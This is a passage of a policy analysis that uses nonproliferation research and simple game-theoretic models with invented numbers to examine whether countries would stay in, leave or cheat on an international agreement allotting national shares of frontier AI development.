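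Verdier sees the same three tiers in the NPT. Mexico and Senegal joined on the treaty's own terms, while South Korea also needed pressure and assurances from the United States. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor it was building there and promised to keep its troops in the country. India, Pakistan and Israel remained outside the treaty.

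He tested the model on how quickly 157 countries ratified the treaty. A country in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour was 41% less likely to ratify at any given time than a similar country without one. A formal superpower guarantee raised the chance by 71%. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join. But the guarantees mattered in his results only after he accounted separately for members of the Rio Pact, an American-led alliance in Latin America. That alliance had the opposite effect, and he could not explain why.

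Ratifications also ran at about half their usual rate from 1977 to 1991. Verdier attributes this to the nuclear exporters no longer agreeing on whom to punish. His model implies that a cartel in this position should offer larger rewards instead, and he says the superpowers didn't. But the Cold War ended just as the exporters began co-operating again, so his data can't separate the effects of the two.

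Verdier leaves the disarmament promise out of his model and can still account for most of the membership. In his view, India would have signed only in return for disarmament, which would have weakened the nuclear protection that kept other states in the treaty. An AI allowance could pose a similar problem if the United States had to give up capabilities it used to protect Japan or South Korea. The model also suggests that dividing the last 20% equally would be a poor way to get countries to sign, since it would give Tuvalu far more than it needed and India far too little.

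### Competition among sellers

Penalties are weak if a state can buy what it needs elsewhere. Gheorghe divides the nuclear market into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to restrict sales. Suppliers compete for market share, so a buyer can use that competition to get lower prices and looser inspections. A buyer with ten potential suppliers has 210 ways to choose four bidders. Thwarters can stop this by organising a cartel, but that is harder when there are more thwarters.

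She traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, when the superpowers did little to restrict the market. Two more did from 1975 to 1990, after the superpowers had set up the exporters' group. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea built a bomb and South Africa gave up its bombs.

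The pattern fits her theory, but a pattern is easy to find among only ten nuclear states. The first seven include the United States and Britain, which are not on her list of countries whose programmes the market helped. She and Verdier also disagree about the exporters' group in the 1980s. She calls it highly effective, but he says it did not meet for thirteen years. The original guidelines may have restrained the main sellers even without meetings, while the group's inactivity made joining the treaty less urgent.

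Gheorghe expected nuclear weapons to spread faster as the world moved from one great power to several. A three-way nuclear arms race among the United States, China and Russia now looms, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. An AI agreement would face such competition in finished models as well as in chips.

### When a latecomer would leave

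Verdier's condition for joining can be adapted to a country that is already in an AI agreement and is thinking about leaving. It stays as long as

*B* + *L* + *P* + *U* ≥ *G*

- *B* is the value of the shared benefits it would lose, such as access to the incumbents' models.
- *L* is the value of other countries' restraint that would end if it left.
- *P* is the cost of the penalties it would face.
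- *U* is the present value of any larger share it has been promised.
- *G* is what it would gain by developing AI without the limit.

*B* and *P* do the work of Verdier's reward and penalty, and *G* replaces the value of a bomb minus its cost.

*L* is small for a single latecomer because hardly any other country would abandon its own restraint if the latecomer left. If Brazil left a 40/40/20 agreement, the United States and China would have little reason to start racing each other. Brazil would escape its own limit and keep nearly all the safety that their restraint provides. *L* is not quite zero, since Argentina might follow. Verdier's results give some support to this distinction, since countries seemed somewhat more likely to ratify the NPT when their neighbours had, but the total number of members made no noticeable difference.

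Now take some invented numbers. A latecomer has *B* = 2, *L* = 1, *P* = 4 and *U* = 0, so it has 7 units of reasons to stay. Its gain from leaving starts at 5 and grows by 25% a year as AI becomes more valuable. It leaves when 5 × 1.25<sup>*t*</sup> exceeds 7, where *t* is the number of years since the agreement began. That happens after about 1.5 years. Other assumptions give different dates:

| Change to the example | When the latecomer leaves |
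|---|---|
| None | After about 1.5 years |
| A promised larger share worth 4 | After about 3.5 years |
| Benefits also grow by 25% a year | After about 2.3 years |
| Penalties also grow by 25% a year | After about 4.9 years |
| Benefits and penalties both grow by 25% a year | Never |

The promise adds only two years because its value is fixed, while the amount it has to offset keeps growing. Doubling every reason to stay, from 7 to 14, would add only about 3.1 years. If the growth rate were 50% a year, the latecomer in the original example would leave after ten months.

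Benefits and penalties might well grow along with the temptation to leave. A country that depended on American models would benefit more as they improved and lose more if the United States cut it off. But good open-weight models would reduce both. If they halved *B* and *P*, the reasons to stay would fall from 7 to 4, and the latecomer would leave immediately.

The formula also treats a unit of penalty as equal to a unit of benefit, which may be wrong. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) studied attempts to reverse nuclear programmes from 1945 to 2012. Lasting commitments to co-operate worked best, while coercion carried the greatest risk of speeding a programme up. A threat may likewise increase *G* as well as *P* if it convinces a government that it needs its own powerful AI for protection. The finding about coercion concerns countries already pursuing the bomb, though, and the threat of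 sanctions seems to have been more useful in stopping countries from starting.

### How one exit could lead to several

So far *P* has been a fixed number, but enforcers have limited money, attention and political support. Suppose they can impose penalties totaling 8, spread evenly over everyone who leaves. If two members are considering leaving, each faces a penalty of 4. With *B* = 2 and *L* = 1, each member's reasons to stay total 7, more than the gain of 5 from leaving, so both stay. With five members considering it, the penalty falls to 1.6 each and the total to 4.6, so all five leave.

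The individual countries are the same in both cases. Each of the five would stay or leave depending on which it expected the others to do, so a rumour or a single prominent exit could have a large effect. This is also why Coe and Vaynman's superpowers could coerce a few states only as long as most others complied willingly.

The agreement becomes more fragile as the gain from leaving grows. The enforcers can keep four would-be leavers in the agreement at once at the start, three after six months, and only two after a year. If one incumbent refused to help and the enforcers' total fell from 8 to 4, they could keep only two in at the start. Exceptions for useful partners, like those made for India, would weaken enforcement in the same way.

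Some penalties remain credible against several countries at once. A military threat against five countries is much less credible than a threat against one, but a chipmaker can refuse to sell to five almost as easily as to one, if it accepts the lost sales. An agreement that relied mainly on withholding chips would therefore be less prone to a cascade, as long as all the important suppliers took part.

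### Whether the incumbents would keep to their 40%

The United States and China must pass the same test, since each has to prefer its 40% to racing, but their numbers would be very different. Few countries could punish either of them, so *P* is small, and neither expects a larger share, so *U* is zero. But *L* is large, because if one started racing, the other would almost certainly follow.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a similar choice for two rivals that agree to pause AI development. Survival is worth 1 to each country and sole strategic control is worth 4, which they split evenly if they do the same thing. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and advancing costs 0.8. These invented values give each country the following payoffs:

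| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

When both pause, for example, each country gets 90% of 3 (1 for survival and 2 for its half of the control), minus 0.2, which is 2.5. Without inspections, each does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1.0. A country that openly left a working agreement would fall from 2.5 to 1.0, because its rival would respond. If it broke the agreement secretly and nobody noticed in time, it would get 3.2. Gan calculates that a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make a secret breach no better than complying, even though most breaches would still succeed.

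A 40/40/20 split makes this harder. As a rough illustration, if we treat a share of permitted risk as a share of control, each incumbent that complies would get 40% of the control instead of half, and its payoff would fall from 2.5 to 2.14. If a race still left the two with half each, inspectors would need a 48% chance of catching a breach in time. Under a 30/30/40 split, they would need about 65%. A larger share for the latecomers gives them more reason to stay but gives the incumbents more reason to cheat, and the agreement can fail if either group defects.

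Gan also finds that the incentive to comply weakens during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier faster. A rival that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. Shorter warning requires more intensive inspections, which in the example cost more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Also capping the number of chips would slow the process, though Gan doesn't include a cap.

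A rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the temptation to race is strongest when two states are nearly level. This is a problem for an AI allowance because the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that the leader has to offer its main rival an equal share, but a rival strong enough to demand one is also the most dangerous if it cheats.

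Much depends on how dangerous the two governments think a race would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two blocs that value winning the race at about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If defecting first gives a bloc at most a 75% chance of winning, a perceived chance of catastrophe of around 10% could be enough to keep both in an agreement. Assuming that losing the race is worth nothing, defecting is worth at most 1.125 (75% of 1.5), compared with 1 for the existing balance, and an 11% risk of losing everything removes the difference. A government that put the risk at 1% would still prefer to race.

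Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, then vary how bad the catastrophe would be. Both states pause without a treaty if they both think it bad enough, and both race if neither does. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races to overtake. One incumbent's preference for its 40% is therefore not enough to get both to pause. The researchers think the conditions for a moratorium are limited at present but improving, because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Governments may fear this less.

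### Three ways of setting the shares

An agreement could fix the shares permanently, review them on a set date, or give a larger share to any country that met a safety standard. To compare these options, suppose there are two latecomers with the original numbers, and each would value a larger share at 8.

**Permanent shares** give the latecomers no prospect of a larger allowance, so both leave after about 1.5 years. The incumbents would like the certainty, and inspectors would always know which limits applied. But permanence could set off a rush before the deadline, as it may have done with India's tests in 1998.

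**A review after three years** gives the latecomers a reason to wait. If each thinks it has an even chance of getting the larger share, the promise is worth 4 units, and they stay until the review. If they get the share, their reasons to stay total 15 units, and they remain until nearly the end of the fifth year. If they don't, the total falls back to 7 while the gain from leaving has grown to 9.8, so both leave at once. The fixed date is dangerous because it can disappoint many countries on the same day, whereas a single disappointed country would face the whole penalty of 8 and stay.

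*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* identifies other problems with a fixed date. Companies could prepare to expand as soon as the limits ended, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments. The advantages of a fixed date are that everyone can see when it has arrived and that earlier treaties have used one.

**A safety standard** would reward careful work and let countries qualify at different times, and a country that failed could try again. But someone has to judge who has qualified, and latecomers would heavily discount the promise if the incumbents could raise the standard whenever a country came close. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a related weakness. Its council of the United States and China can expand "as appropriate and necessary", most likely to states with significant power or leverage over AI. A country can't put much value on a promise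 that vague, and it might reasonably decide to acquire leverage to improve its chances of joining.

Adopting a standard also means deciding where new entrants' larger shares come from. If the world total stays at 1 in 10,000 a year, they must come from others, probably the incumbents. Raising the total to accommodate entrants would increase the danger.

The best design is probably a combination. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out the safety conditions for relaxing the limits. The same body could set the conditions for a larger national share and publish them well before the first review. Latecomers would then know the requirements, and fewer of them would be waiting for the same vote. The paper also suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest construction of a large data centre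 so far took about that long. The notice period would give the enforcers some time to organise penalties.

Under all three designs, the gain from leaving keeps growing. A promised share only delays departure, and the incumbents would have to use that time to make membership more valuable.

### Companies, pride and measurement error

All these models treat a country as a single decision-maker. Gheorghe can justify this for nuclear exports, because companies needed their governments' permission to sell. But an AI company can publish a model in an afternoon, perhaps against its government's wishes. A company might also spend heavily to persuade its government to leave an agreement that the government wants to stay in.

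Pride is easy to add to the formula but hard to measure. If a latecomer feels that it loses 1 unit of dignity by accepting a smaller share, it leaves after about ten months instead of 18. Verdier thinks India stayed out of the NPT because it would have taken unusually large concessions to get it to join, while the scholars he argues with stress its anger at discrimination. Both explanations fit India's refusal to sign, and we can't use a model to distinguish them unless someone finds a way to measure the anger separately.

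The models also assume that governments know the numbers. In the original example, the latecomer would leave after six months if its reasons to stay were 20% weaker than the negotiators thought, and after 2.3 years if they were 20% stronger. No government could estimate the value of future AI access that precisely.

Errors in measuring risk do a different kind of damage. They weaken deterrence, because a penalty deters only if compliant countries can expect to avoid it. If inspectors penalise half the countries that exceed their share and mistakenly penalise 30% of those that don't, exceeding the share raises a country's chance of punishment by only 20 percentage points. A penalty of 4 then adds only 0.8 to the expected penalty for exceeding it. Harsher penalties would restore the deterrent, but they would also fall on more countries that had stayed within their share.
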